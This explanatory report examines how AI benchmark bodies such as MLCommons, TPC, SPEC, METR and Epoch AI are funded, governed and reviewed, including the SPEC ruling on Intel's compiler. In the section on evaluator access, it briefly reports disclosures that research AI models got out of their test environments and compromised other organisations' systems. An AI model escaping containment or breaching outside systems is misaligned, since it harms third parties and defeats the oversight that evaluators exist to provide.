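# Trust in AI benchmarks: how the organisations that measure AI are funded, governed and checked

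## What AI measurement bodies do and who pays them

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Some benchmarks test capabilities, such as mathematics or programming, and others test safety, such as whether a chatbot will help someone make a weapon. Measurement bodies are the organisations that build benchmarks, run tests on AI systems or publish the results. They include industry associations, charities, private companies and public institutes. Developers are the companies that build the models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An evaluator is a measurement body that assesses the dangers or safeguards of a developer's models.

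Buyers, investors and governments rely on benchmark scores, but few of them can check a score themselves. Most measurement bodies depend on developers, or on people close to developers, for money, staff or access to models. How much a score can be trusted therefore depends partly on the institution behind it, including who funds that institution and who can stop it from publishing a result.

### From one question to a ranking

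Suppose a test question asks how many bags of rolls a school must buy if it needs 100 rolls and a baker sells them in bags of six. A tester puts the question into a prompt, the text that a model receives, and adds an instruction to reply with only a number. The answer key lists 17, because 16 bags contain only 96 rolls.

Suppose a benchmark question asks how many bags someone needs to buy, and the answer key says 17. Model A replies "17" and gets a point. Model B replies "16.67" and gets none, because the division is right but bags are sold whole. Model C replies "Seventeen bags". A teacher would accept that, but a scoring program that looks for an exact match with the key will reject it. Staff at the measurement body therefore have to decide whether the program should extract the number from the sentence, and their decision changes C's score even though the model is the same. This decision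 comes up often. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models in *Measuring what Matters* and found exact matching in 81.3% of them.

Suppose the benchmark has 500 questions of this sort, and A gets 430 right and C gets 425. A ranks first, with 86% to C's 85%. With 500 questions, the standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is about 1.6 percentage points on each score, so C could easily rank first on a new set of 500. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

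The tester also has to decide whether to test the model alone or with surrounding software such as a calculator. The paper that introduced GSM8K, a well-known set of grade-school maths problems, gave its model a calculator. Anyone who ran the same questions without one would measure something slightly different under the same name.

Real benchmarks look much like the invented one. MMLU, for years the most popular test of general knowledge, has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in fields such as law, medicine and philosophy. TIME reported a score of 92.3% for OpenAI's o1 model in 2024. Marius Hobbhahn, who directs the evaluator Apollo Research, told the magazine that 100% is often impossible on such tests because some answers in the key are wrong.

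Rankings often combine several benchmarks, so their publishers must also choose how much weight to give each one. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, publishes an Intelligence Index whose version 5.0 covers nine evaluations in four categories, with each category counting for 25% of the total. In figures that Sebastian Raschka collected, Mistral Large 4 scores 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for the general category, which gives 26.0 overall. If coding counted for half and the other categories for a sixth each, the overall score would be 23.7. Both weightings are defensible, but a developer whose models are good at coding has a reason to prefer the second.

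### Contamination, hold-out sets, validity and conflicts of interest

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model can answer an arithmetic question correctly without doing the arithmetic. Bean and colleagues consider contamination likely even when developers act in good faith.

The usual defence is a hold-out set, a batch of questions that the measurement body keeps from developers so that it can check scores independently. If a model does far better on the published questions than on equally hard held-out ones, it was probably trained on the published ones. But outsiders cannot inspect the held-out questions either. *IBIB* (2026), a paper that ranks business AI systems on a private test set, acknowledges this drawback.

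Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability or risk its makers claim it measures. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from a maths exam taken without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to handle, so a high score is weak evidence of skill at arithmetic with large numbers, which language models struggle with.

A conflict of interest is a financial or personal tie that could bias an evaluator, or lead a reasonable outsider to suspect bias. *IBIB* was written entirely by employees of Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses, and several of the eleven systems it ranks come from Iterate.ai's competitors. The paper discloses this and publishes no result for Iterate.ai. The disclosure gives readers a reason to discount the ranking, but they can't tell by how much.

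### Who uses the scores

A company that wants a model for its customer-service desk cannot easily judge the candidates, so it looks at scores. Economists use the term "credence good" for a product whose quality the buyer has to take largely on trust, and *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI capabilities. The paper also describes a loop in which investors fund developers with high scores, which makes high scores worth more and gives developers more reason to chase them. The loop is plausible, but the paper builds it into a simulation and does not measure it in real markets.

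Governments have begun to write evaluation into law. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them using standardised protocols. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), frontier developers in Illinois with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission independent compliance audits from January 2028 and publish summaries.

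Developers also put scores in their launch announcements. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a post from May 2026, notes that Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis run some of their own tests after a release, but that people mostly cite other numbers. Journalists who report on AI progress also use leaderboards and, as *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) points out, help sustain them.

Bias in a benchmark score does more harm than noise, because random errors go both ways and shrink as questions are added, while bias pushes the score in the same direction however many questions there are. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes a leaderboard that introduced bias by letting a few favoured developers test many variants in private and release only the best. A buyer who trusts such a score can end up paying for the wrong model, and an honest competitor loses the sale. An inflated safety score is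 more serious because it can help a dangerous model reach the public. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) warns that decisions on regulation, funding and deployment already rest on questionable interpretations of results, including inflated claims about reasoning based on GPQA, a respected science benchmark.

### Who pays the measurement bodies

A consortium is an association whose member organisations fund, write and govern a benchmark together. The main one in AI is MLCommons, which has over 125 members and affiliates, including startups, large companies, academics and nonprofits. It has published more than 72,000 results from MLPerf, its tests of how fast computer systems run AI. Many of the companies that fund MLCommons sell the products it measures.

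METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It relies on donations and takes no money from AI companies, but it does use large amounts of free tokens, the units by which these companies charge for use of their models.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that publishes data on AI and builds benchmarks, has a more mixed income. Its *Funders* page lists gifts of $70,000 or more. Those with a stated amount total about $50 million since 2022, of which about $47.8 million came from one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch AI also does paid work for developers. OpenAI paid for Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, which led to a dispute, and Google DeepMind and xAI have bought model evaluations. Epoch AI keeps part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. Before taking on a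 partner, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over what it can publish.

**Customers and investors.** Arena runs a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a ranking. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the company supports itself by offering evaluations to enterprises, model labs and developers, so it ranks models made by some of its own customers. Artificial Analysis gives away much of its data and sells the rest. According to its *Access the world's leading insights on AI*, a subscription costs $417 a month per user on a yearly plan, with custom prices for large organisations. Companies like these also answer to investors, who expect growth.

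Taxpayers fund the public institutes that several governments have set up to test AI. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) names ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Public money means an institute doesn't have to sell anything to developers, but it doesn't give the institute access to their systems. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was unable to verify the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the public had only OpenAI's assurance that they worked.

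These labels describe each organisation's main source of money, but an organisation can have several. METR's supporters include AISI, and METR earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

| Type | Who pays | Who decides what to test | Who can stop publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium (MLCommons) | Member organisations | Working groups of members and outside experts | The consortium, under rules its members write |
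| Nonprofit (METR, Epoch AI) | Donors, plus some contracts | Its own staff, with a say for the client in commissioned work | The nonprofit; developers can seek redactions where they supply confidential access |
| Company (Arena, Artificial Analysis) | Customers and investors | The company; on Arena, visitors write the prompts | The company; on Arena, a developer can withdraw an unreleased model but not a public one |
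| Public institute (AISI) | Taxpayers | The institute and its government | The government; a developer can prevent a test by withholding the model |

The last column depends at least as much on whether the model is already public as on who pays. Anyone can buy access to a public model and test it. Under Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena will finish any test of a public model once it begins and release the score, while the developer of an unreleased model sees the result privately and may withdraw the model early. People want the most worrying safety questions answered before release, when the developer controls access to the model regardless of who funds the evaluator.

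### The central difficulty

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, observe that frontier developers largely control what gets assessed, who runs the tests, who pays and what becomes public. These companies hold the money, the models and much of the expertise, so a measurement body would lose a great deal by cutting every tie to them. But it would have trouble persuading anyone of its findings if it relied on them for everything.

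Credit ratings show what can happen when the organisation being measured pays. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade their securities, and a bank that failed to get the top grade from one agency could go to another. This gave agencies a reason to be lenient, and securities built on risky mortgages carried top ratings until the housing market fell. Kalkar and colleagues see the same incentive wherever AI developers can shop around for an evaluator. They propose a compulsory fund that developers pay into, with a separate administrator who picks the evaluator.

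A fund of that kind would address the funding problem, but access is a harder one. *Who checks what AI can do?* (Thorsten Holz, August 2026) points to recent disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that research models had got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Nobody outside those companies, including an evaluator who kept a safe distance from them, could have discovered or verified what had happened.

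Separation from developers also makes it harder for evaluators to get the expertise they need. METR's head, Elizabeth Barnes, has explained that it must understand how developers train their models to judge their safety arguments, so it competes with them for the same staff. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing safety and benchmarking groups too closely tied to the top developers. AI companies and safety officials answered that the field has always been small, and that people from the frontier labs are well suited to evaluating models.

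METR takes no fees, but its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that the work relies on good relationships with companies, and that this affected the design of the exercise and which redactions METR opposed.

Most current arrangements fall somewhere in between. An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator with access to a developer's systems and staff much like an employee's. OpenAI announced an embedded evaluator programme with four organisations in November 2026. The organisations may publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes critics who find the access far narrower than an employee's. Evaluators have their own standard, AEF-1, in which the AI Evaluator Forum sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. It covers access to models,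 payment that depends on the result, and when a person with a conflict of interest must step aside.

Commercial pressure comes from whoever pays for a score or profits from it. Governance pressure comes from whoever votes on the tests, grants access or approves the report. Methodological pressure would remain even if the funding and governance were faultless, because questions leak, answer keys contain mistakes and tests drift away from what users need. Dave and colleagues simulated a market in which benchmarks gave more weight to reasoning and coding than consumers did. In the simulation, switching from public to secret questions brought scores closer to user satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened the gap on a few.

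## How MLCommons is funded and who votes in it

MLCommons grew out of its MLPerf speed tests, which began in 2018. Peter Mattson, an engineer at Google, founded the consortium behind MLPerf and is now president of MLCommons. In slides explaining the change from MLPerf to MLCommons, the organisation said that "dedicated and neutral staff" would help the tests grow, make submitting results easier and keep MLPerf going in the long run. Companies would have to join before they could submit a result, and the working groups that write the tests would become members-only. Academics could join for free.

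MLCommons became a legal entity in Delaware in 2020. According to MLCommons (2021), it had more than 50 founding members, and its early board included people from Alibaba, Facebook, Google, Intel and Nvidia, plus one professor, Vijay Janapa Reddi of Harvard. Most of the directors therefore came from companies that sell AI hardware or buy a lot of it.

### A business league, not a charity

Under US tax law, MLCommons is a business league, like a chamber of commerce. A business league exists to improve conditions for a line of business, whereas a charity must serve the public. Donors can usually deduct gifts to a charity from their taxable income, but ProPublica's *Mlcommons Association* notes that gifts to MLCommons are not deductible.

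The form suits a benchmark that competitors share, because a league has to serve its whole industry rather than particular firms. But it doesn't require the directors to put buyers first. MLCommons' official purposes are to advance machine learning as a science and increase its benefit to society. Its founding slides were more openly commercial, listing "Grow ML markets and make the world a better place" as the first of five principles.

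### Where the money comes from

Revenue rose almost sixfold in four years, and 2024 was the first year in which MLCommons spent more than it took in.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Surplus or deficit | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $1.37m | $0.60m | +$0.77m | $0.77m |
| 2021 | $2.32m | $1.37m | +$0.95m | $1.72m |
| 2022 | $2.99m | $1.69m | +$1.30m | $3.68m |
| 2023 | $4.14m | $2.91m | +$1.23m | $4.91m |
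| 2024 | $7.82m | $8.17m | −$0.35m | $4.55m |

In the filings that ProPublica has collected, MLCommons reports at least 95% of each year's revenue as "program services", the heading a hospital would use for patients' bills. The full 2024 return, which the website Siviq reproduces, splits the $7.54 million of program revenue into $4.43 million of sponsorship and $3.11 million of membership dues. MLCommons also earned $0.27 million from investments and received no donations.

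Sponsorship brought in more than dues did, and more than MLCommons' total revenue for 2023. The return does not list the sponsors. Epoch AI, by contrast, publishes a list of its larger donors.

Expenses rose by $5.26 million in 2024, to nearly three times the 2023 figure. MLCommons has no employees and hires contractors for almost all of its work. It spent $6.24 million on outside consultants, 76% of its total expenses, including $2.73 million on engineers and $2.68 million on other program consultants. A management company, Vital Technical Marketing, runs most of the meetings and handles the finances. The tax return lists no pay for any officer, but two contractors were paid a total of $1.09 million for "ED service". "ED" presumably stands for executive director, a post that two people held that year.

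Safety testing is the most likely reason for the jump, since a new project with its own sponsors would explain why income and consultants' fees rose sharply together. In a 2024 email thread with Kanter, the outgoing executive director, Mattson told members that MLCommons had begun a safety benchmarking effort "with dedicated support from industry sponsors". Rebecca Weiss, who had spent six months on that effort, took over as interim executive director and planned to release a first full version of the benchmark, which became AILuminate, by the end of the year. The link to safety testing is an inference, because the tax return does not divide spending by project and MLCommons was also expanding its tests for personal computers and cars at the time.

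No outside accountant audited MLCommons' 2024 accounts. An external tax accountant prepares the return, and the executive director and finance committee review it. MLCommons has a conflict-of-interest policy but no whistleblower policy. At the start of each official meeting, it reminds people who have signed the conflict-of-interest policy to disclose any changes.

### Fees and votes

The fee schedule in MLCommons' *Get Involved* sorts members by size and type.

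| Membership | Who can join | Annual dues | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, large | Companies with 500 or more full-time employees | $90,000 | Yes |
| General, small | Companies with 10 to 499 | $18,000 | Yes |
| General, academic | Faculty at nonprofit institutions | Free | Yes |
| Automotive sponsor | Organisations interested only in automotive tests | $18,000 | Limited |
| Observer, large | Nonprofits and public bodies with 500 or more | $90,000 | No |
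| Observer, small | Nonprofits and public bodies with 10 to 499 | $18,000 | No |
| Observer, very small or individual | Organisations with up to nine employees, and individuals | Free | No |

Every paying member also owes a one-time initiation fee equal to a year's dues, so a large company pays $180,000 in its first year. An earlier schedule, MLCommons' *Join Our Community*, listed dues of $75,000 for large companies and $15,000 for small ones. The dues on the newer page are exactly 20% higher for both, and the page has a notice that fees would go up on 1 June 2025. The newer dues probably already include that increase, but the notice could refer to a further one.

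Paying companies can submit results, chair working groups, vote in elections and stand for office. Paying observers get everything a company of their size gets except the vote. A government laboratory with 600 staff would pay $90,000 a year and have no vote, while a chip start-up with 12 staff would pay $18,000 and have one. Academics, who are almost the only voters from outside business, get voting membership after six months as individual members.

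Anyone who doesn't want to join can become an affiliate. Affiliates may follow the open working groups as "silent participants", but they can't take part in the benchmarks.

### How much a departing member could hurt

Dues give a rough idea of how much financial pressure a member can apply. MLCommons probably charged large companies $75,000 in 2024. At that rate, 42 companies would account for all of that year's dues, and 105 would match its total revenue. At the current rate of $90,000, it would take 87 to match that revenue. The 125 or so members include academics, individuals and small start-ups, who all join free according to MLCommons' *Our Members*, so dues alone almost certainly could not support the 2024 budget.

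If five large companies had left before paying their 2024 dues, MLCommons would have lost $375,000, which is 12% of its dues but less than 5% of its revenue. Its deficit would have roughly doubled, from $349,000 to $724,000, and its reserves could have covered a deficit that size for about six years.

If the sponsors had instead held back half of their money and MLCommons had kept spending as before, the deficit would have been $2.56 million. A deficit of that size each year would have used up the reserves in under two years. MLCommons has no payroll, so it could have cut its spending quickly, but the project that the sponsors were paying for would probably have shrunk or stopped.

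If a big hardware maker left, MLCommons would lose more than its dues. MLCommons' *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* lists 24 participating organisations, including AMD, Google, Intel and Nvidia. A hardware comparison without Nvidia would be much less useful to buyers. Members also lend MLCommons the engineers who build the tests, and neither the tax return nor the fee schedule gives a value for their time.

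### The directors and their employers

The MLCommons board is elected, with some seats reserved for particular groups. The 2024 election covered one academic seat, one seat for a small organisation and two general seats (Kanter, 2024, *Congratulations and Welcome to our new WG Chairs and BoD members*). All four incumbents were re-elected.

MLCommons had nine voting directors, according to its 2024 tax return. The employers below come from MLCommons' *Leadership* page, except for Carole-Jean Wu's. That page still lists Wu at Facebook AI Research, while USENIX's *Carole-Jean Wu* gives the current name, Meta.

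| Director | Post at MLCommons | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Peter Mattson | President | Google |
| Carole-Jean Wu | Vice-president | Meta |
| Vijay Janapa Reddi | Vice-president | Harvard University |
| Ritika Borkar | Secretary | Nvidia |
| Sally Doherty | Treasurer | Graphcore, an AI chip company |
| Peter Baldwin | Director | Myrtle.ai, which designs hardware and software for running AI |
| Ramesh Chukka | Director | Intel |
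| James Goel | Director | Qualcomm |
| Peng Zhou | Director | Not on the leadership page |

At least seven of the nine directors work for companies, each for a different one. The tax return describes all nine as independent. On that form, "independent" means roughly that a director takes no significant pay from the organisation and does no significant business with it. An Nvidia employee can meet that definition while voting on tests of Nvidia's products.

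Some directors also have past ties to the companies that MLCommons measures. Mattson founded a research group at Nvidia, and Doherty worked there until 2016, so at least three of the nine directors have worked for Nvidia. David Kanter, who now runs MLPerf, has consulted for Intel, Nvidia, Qualcomm and Microsoft. Most people who understand AI hardware well enough to test it learned about it by working for the companies that make it.

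MLCommons directors spend between one and three and a half hours a week on the organisation, according to its tax return, so the working groups do much of the detailed work. Kanter named 19 people who won working group chairs in 2024, and 12 of them worked for companies, including three at Google and two at Nvidia. Company employees won most of the groups with commercial benchmarks, with chairs from Meta for training, AMD for inference, Samsung for mobile devices and Nvidia for power consumption. People without a company affiliation did better in groups such as datasets, science and medicine. Mattson, whose employer also develops AI models, won the safety group.

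### Antitrust notices and export limits

Competitors who meet to write rules could also use the meetings to fix prices or shut out a rival. A company that wins a US antitrust case can normally collect three times its losses. Under a 1993 law, joint research ventures that report their membership to the government can, in certain circumstances, limit the damages they owe to actual losses, but they are still subject to antitrust rules. MLCommons first filed under the law in September 2020 and has since reported changes in its membership.

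These reports give outsiders a dated record of who joins and leaves. The Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2025) lists 12 organisations and 20 individuals that had joined, including HP, NetApp and the Chinese company Huawei. It also lists nine organisations that had left, including the Chinese server makers Inspur and xFusion. Another notice followed within two weeks and recorded five arrivals and three departures, all individuals or little-known companies. A notice published in March 2026 added the Taiwanese manufacturer Inventec, which was then among the new submitters to MLPerf Inference v6.0.

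Huawei's position is awkward because it is on the Entity List, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) list of foreign organisations that face export restrictions. According to MLCommons' earlier membership page, listed companies could join but had only the rights of affiliates, which ruled out work on benchmarks. According to the newer page, they can take part in "Open Initiatives". MLCommons' storage and safety groups don't require membership, but its training and inference groups are restricted to members and affiliates. If "open" means that no membership is required, Huawei could help to write a safety test but not the main tests of AI chips.

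The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), another computing consortium, has had the same problem. It lobbied for a clarification of US policy, and in June 2025 it invited listed companies back to work on energy-efficiency standards (SPEC, 2025). In *The EAR and "Standards-Related Activities"*, the Linux Foundation interprets the export rules as allowing a wide range of work on standards, including later revision and maintenance. That might include work on a benchmark that members keep revising. While the limits last, buyers who use MLPerf to compare hardware may find little information about some of Nvidia's Chinese competitors.

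### How TPC divides votes

The Transaction Processing Performance Council, which runs benchmarks for database systems, gives companies a more direct say. Under the *Bylaws of the Transaction Processing Performance Council* (2023), every full member appoints a director, so the board grows with the membership. Committee members can vote in technical subcommittees but have no board seat. Associate members, such as universities, governments and consultants, can attend meetings but not vote.

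TPC also denies a vote to public bodies that join as associates, but they can get one by joining as full members. The only voting class open to a government agency in MLCommons' schedule is automotive sponsor, and that vote is limited.

Most decisions by TPC's board need two-thirds of the votes cast, but a simple majority can elect committees or rule that a published result broke the rules. A company and its subsidiaries share one board seat, so a large group can't gain extra votes through its subsidiaries. Changing the bylaws requires the written consent of two-thirds of all directors. When attendance is low, five directors can pass a new rule, because a quorum never requires more than seven.

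TPC charges no application fee, and its board sets the annual dues. Two similar bodies publish their fees. A full member of the Storage Performance Council (SPC) pays $12,000 a year and appoints a director. LDBC, a council for graph-database benchmarks, charges companies £2,200, non-commercial institutions £1,100 and sponsors £8,800, according to its *becoming a member*. MLCommons charges large companies far more, though it also runs many more benchmarks, and it gives nonprofits no discount.

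### Control by members or restraint by rivals

One concern is that the companies MLCommons measures also run it. They hold most of the board seats and supply nearly all the funding, and their employees chair the most important working groups. A government that wants a say in the tests can pay $90,000 a year but still not get a vote.

The defence of this arrangement is that the companies have competing interests. A rule that favoured Nvidia's chips would reduce sales for AMD, Intel and Qualcomm, which all have engineers who could spot it. The 2024 filing lists no director from AMD, but an AMD employee co-chairs the inference group. Meta buys huge amounts of hardware, so it has reason to want accurate numbers. MLCommons' founding slides also state a preference for "grudging consensus" over 51/49 votes, which makes it harder for a narrow majority to impose a test that suits its own products.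 The slides state this only as a principle, whereas TPC wrote its two-thirds rule into its bylaws.

This defence is fairly convincing for disputes over who comes first, but it is weaker because rivals do not all put in the same effort. In its message about Inference v6.0, MLCommons credits four people with driving one of the tests. Three of them, including the task force chair, work for Nvidia, and the fourth works for AMD. A company that can spare more engineers gets more chances to shape the details, even if every member has the same vote. MLPerf has competitors check the results before publication, and whether AMD can catch a biased rule depends partly on how they do this.

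Rivalry between members is a weak check on the benchmarks where the members' interests align. They all gain when customers buy more AI hardware, and none gains from a test that puts customers off AI hardware altogether. Buyers, public laboratories and consumer groups are the most likely to ask for such a test, but most of them have no vote, and the buyers that do, such as Meta and Google, also sell AI products. The problem is worse for AILuminate, because every developer whose model passes a lenient safety test benefits from it and has little reason to complain.

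## How competing companies review each other's benchmark results

Computer companies have been checking each other's speed claims since the late 1980s, long before MLPerf. The practice began with databases. Banks and shops were moving transactions such as cash withdrawals onto computers, and every vendor wanted to show that its system could handle the most per second.

Many vendors based their claims on TP1, a test from IBM. *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years* (Shanley, 1998) explains why few people believed the results. TP1 left out the network and the people at the terminals, which made systems look faster than they would be in a real bank. Its definition was also loose, and nobody supervised the tests.

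In April 1985 the computer scientist Jim Gray and 24 others published a stricter test, DebitCredit, in an anonymous magazine article. It included the network and the users, and 95% of transactions had to finish in under a second. Vendors also had to state the full cost of the system, including five years of maintenance. But nobody had the power to enforce these requirements, and vendors often dropped the ones that hurt their scores while still advertising their results under the DebitCredit name.

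Omri Serlin, an industry analyst, then persuaded eight companies to form TPC in August 1988. TPC published its first benchmark, TPC-A, in November 1989. Each result had to come with a full disclosure report containing the test data, an idea TPC traces to Gray. Rivals read the reports and began complaining as soon as the first results came out in 1990. TPC had no way of settling complaints, so it created one. Since then, a technical board has investigated each challenge and made a recommendation, and the member companies have voted on it. If they find a serious breach, TPC removes the result immediately.

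The outside auditors came later, after a scandal. In April 1993 the Standish Group, a consulting firm, accused Oracle of adding an option to its database software purely to raise its TPC-A scores. Oracle replied that it had followed the written rules. Shanley, who wrote the history for TPC, concedes that Oracle had a point, since the rules did not mention the practice. That September TPC banned "benchmark specials", features meant mainly to raise a score without helping real users. TPC never ruled on Oracle's option, but Oracle withdrew all its results by October 1994 rather than test the option against the new ban.

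TPC also began to certify auditors, who must approve every result before a company submits or advertises it. Until then TPC could act only after publication, when a false result might already have cost a competitor sales. The member companies still have some power over the auditors, because TPC's board can revoke an auditor's certification by a simple majority, though an auditor who angers only one vendor is fairly safe.

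### A round of MLPerf

MLPerf relies more on the competitors. Before each round, a working group sets the tasks, the rules and a schedule. For tests of training speed, it also sets a quality target, such as a level of accuracy, and the score is the time the model takes to reach it. Without a target, a company could stop training early and report a very fast time for a model that doesn't work.

Companies then run the tests on their own machines and submit the results with their code and logs. They enter each result in one of two divisions. The closed division is for comparing systems directly, so everyone has to use an equivalent model. For training, *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) specifies a mathematically identical model with the same starting values, training schedule and data processing, and limits changes to the settings. The type and amount of hardware can differ, so a buyer who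 compares two closed results still has to check how many chips each company used.

In the open division, companies may change the model or the training method, as long as they keep the same data and measure of quality. An engineer can, for example, submit a smaller model that reaches the same accuracy. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019), which covers the speed of trained models, warns that open results are generally not comparable with closed ones or with each other. Companies must document how their open entries depart from the closed rules. They must also label each system as available, in preview or still in research and development, so that readers know whether they can buy it.

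After the deadline, software checks the files and logs for breaches of the rules. Then the submitters inspect each other's code and results. *MLPerf HPC* (2021) describes a version of the benchmark for scientific supercomputers, in which the review also includes a step called hyperparameter borrowing. Hyperparameters are settings that engineers choose before training, such as how much the model changes after each batch of data. A company may copy a rival's settings and run its own system again. It is then less likely to lose just because a competitor guessed better settings, but the competitor has to share the settings it found.

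Under MLPerf's rules, a reviewer who finds a problem files an objection and should discuss it with the company concerned. If they can't agree, the review committee decides. Reviewers are not supposed to "litigate details in an effort to disqualify competitors". With a two-thirds vote of the submitters, the committee can also set the rules aside, or exclude an entry that it considers deceptive or of no interest to the community. Its decisions do not create precedents, so a working group that wants a decision to apply in future has to write it into the rules.

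In a round with 24 submitters, about the size of Inference v6.0, excluding an entry would take 16 votes, so nine companies could block the exclusion. Some submitters build servers around another submitter's chips, which gives them a reason not to vote against their supplier. The high threshold therefore protects a large company with many business partners as well as a small one with a few hostile rivals.

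Submitters can disagree even about small procedural questions, as they did on GitHub in August 2022 over late entries to MLPerf. One wanted all submitters to agree on a grace period so that they wouldn't have to vote on it in future rounds. Another answered that nobody could claim an exemption for not having read the rules, though MLPerf was usually generous to newcomers.

MLPerf Inference also audits some entries. *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* (Jiang, 2022) allows an auditor to look into anything that seems suspicious and requires the auditor to record the company's answers. A company can correct or withdraw a faulty entry before MLCommons publishes the results. Companies may also advertise unreviewed MLPerf results, but MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require them to disclose that the results are unverified. Only MLCommons members and approved test partners can submit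 results for review.

### The Intel compiler ruling

SPEC reviews processor results more lightly than TPC reviews database results.

| | TPC | SPEC CPU | MLPerf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks a result before publication | A certified auditor | Other companies, if the tester wants SPEC to publish it | Software, then the other submitters, with audits of some Inference entries |
| Can a company publish without review? | No | Yes, under the same rules | Yes, if it labels the result unverified |
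| Who settles disputes | Member companies, by simple majority | SPEC | A review committee, with a two-thirds vote of submitters to exclude an entry |

SPEC CPU measures how fast a computer runs a set of real programs. SPEC supplies the programs as source code, which the tester uses a compiler to translate into instructions for the processor. A good compiler makes most programs faster, but a compiler maker can also write an optimisation that helps one program in the test and very little else.

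In February 2024 SPEC ruled that Intel's compiler had used advance knowledge of a test program's code and data to make a change with "narrow applicability". The program, xalancbmk, converts documents from one format to another. SPEC cited rule 1.4 of its CPU 2017 rules. Under that rule, as SPEC (2020) set it out, publishing a result means claiming that the methods behind it also speed up programs outside the test.

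ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) counted more than 2,000 results affected by the ruling. A day later the site raised its count to over 2,500, and Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* put the number above 2,600. Most of the results were for servers with Intel's fourth-generation Xeon processors, known as Sapphire Rapids.

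Michael Larabel of the website Phoronix estimated that the optimisation could have raised overall scores by 9% for speed, the time to finish one job, and 4% for throughput, the amount of work done at once. Xalancbmk is one of ten programs in each suite, and SPEC combines their scores with a geometric mean, multiplying the ten together and taking the tenth root. If the other nine scores stay the same, xalancbmk's score has to rise to about 2.4 times its former level (1.09 to the power of ten) to raise the overall score by 9%, and to about 1.5 times to raise it by 4%.

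ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compared an affected HPE server with a newer Dell server whose compiler lacked the optimisation. The two had nearly identical processor cores, but the Dell's ran at higher clock speeds. The Dell won nine of the ten tests and did markedly worse on xalancbmk. Comparing two different servers can't isolate the compiler's effect, but this is the pattern one would expect if the optimisation had inflated the HPE result.

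SPEC did not explain in its note on the results how the problem was found. Morphy, in *Intel appears to have pulled a fast one on benchmark tests*, attributes the discovery to an internal SPEC audit, but the other press reports do not mention one. The affected compiler versions run from 2022.0 to 2023.0, so the earliest results had probably stood for about two years. SPEC added its note only after Intel had removed the optimisation, which led ServeTheHome to suspect that people had known about it for some time. By then Intel had launched its next generation of processors, and the note came too late for anyone who had relied on the scores when buying a Sapphire Rapids server.

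AMD, Arm, IBM and Nvidia sit on the SPEC CPU committee with Intel, according to SPEC (2026), and as its competitors they had good reason to look for the problem. But SPEC CPU has no independent auditor, and its rules rely on the tester's honesty. The first stage of review lasts 24 hours and includes only companies that submit results, according to SPEC (2024). Many of the affected results came from server makers such as Dell and HPE, which used Intel's compiler and may not have known what it did.

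Repeating the test would not have exposed the problem either, because anyone who used the same server and compiler would have got the same inflated score. To find the optimisation, a reviewer would have had to study the compiled program or notice that similar programs did not speed up as much.

SPEC left the results in its database with the note attached, although headlines described them as invalidated. It refused to publish new results that used the optimisation, and its rules also allowed it to demand new tests. Leaving the old scores there keeps the record complete, but buyers who see only the number, for instance in a sales presentation, will miss the note.

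SPEC tightened the rule when it released SPEC CPU 2026 in May 2026, explicitly banning benchmark specials more than 30 years after TPC did. SPEC now counts a method as a benchmark special if, for example, it recognises the test by name or depends on information that could only have come from the test. A company can defend a method by showing that it speeds up at least one independently written real program by more than 1.75%. The company must compare the median of ten runs with the method on to the median of ten with it off, and let SPEC inspect the code. If the evidence is mixed or inconclusive, SPEC uses more subjective criteria.

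Unlike the old rule, the new one gives reviewers something definite to argue about. But its threshold is low, and a company with enough engineers could search through a lot of software for one piece of code that gains 2%.

### Missing results and heavy tuning

Reviewers can only check what companies submit. The 24 participants in Inference v6.0 are few compared with the whole membership of MLCommons, though many members sell no hardware and so have no poor results to hide. When a chip maker doesn't take part, buyers can't tell whether it did badly, lacked the staff or saw no point in submitting. Cost may deter some companies. TPC tests could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or even millions, according to Shanley, and MLPerf submitters normally have to pay membership dues as well.

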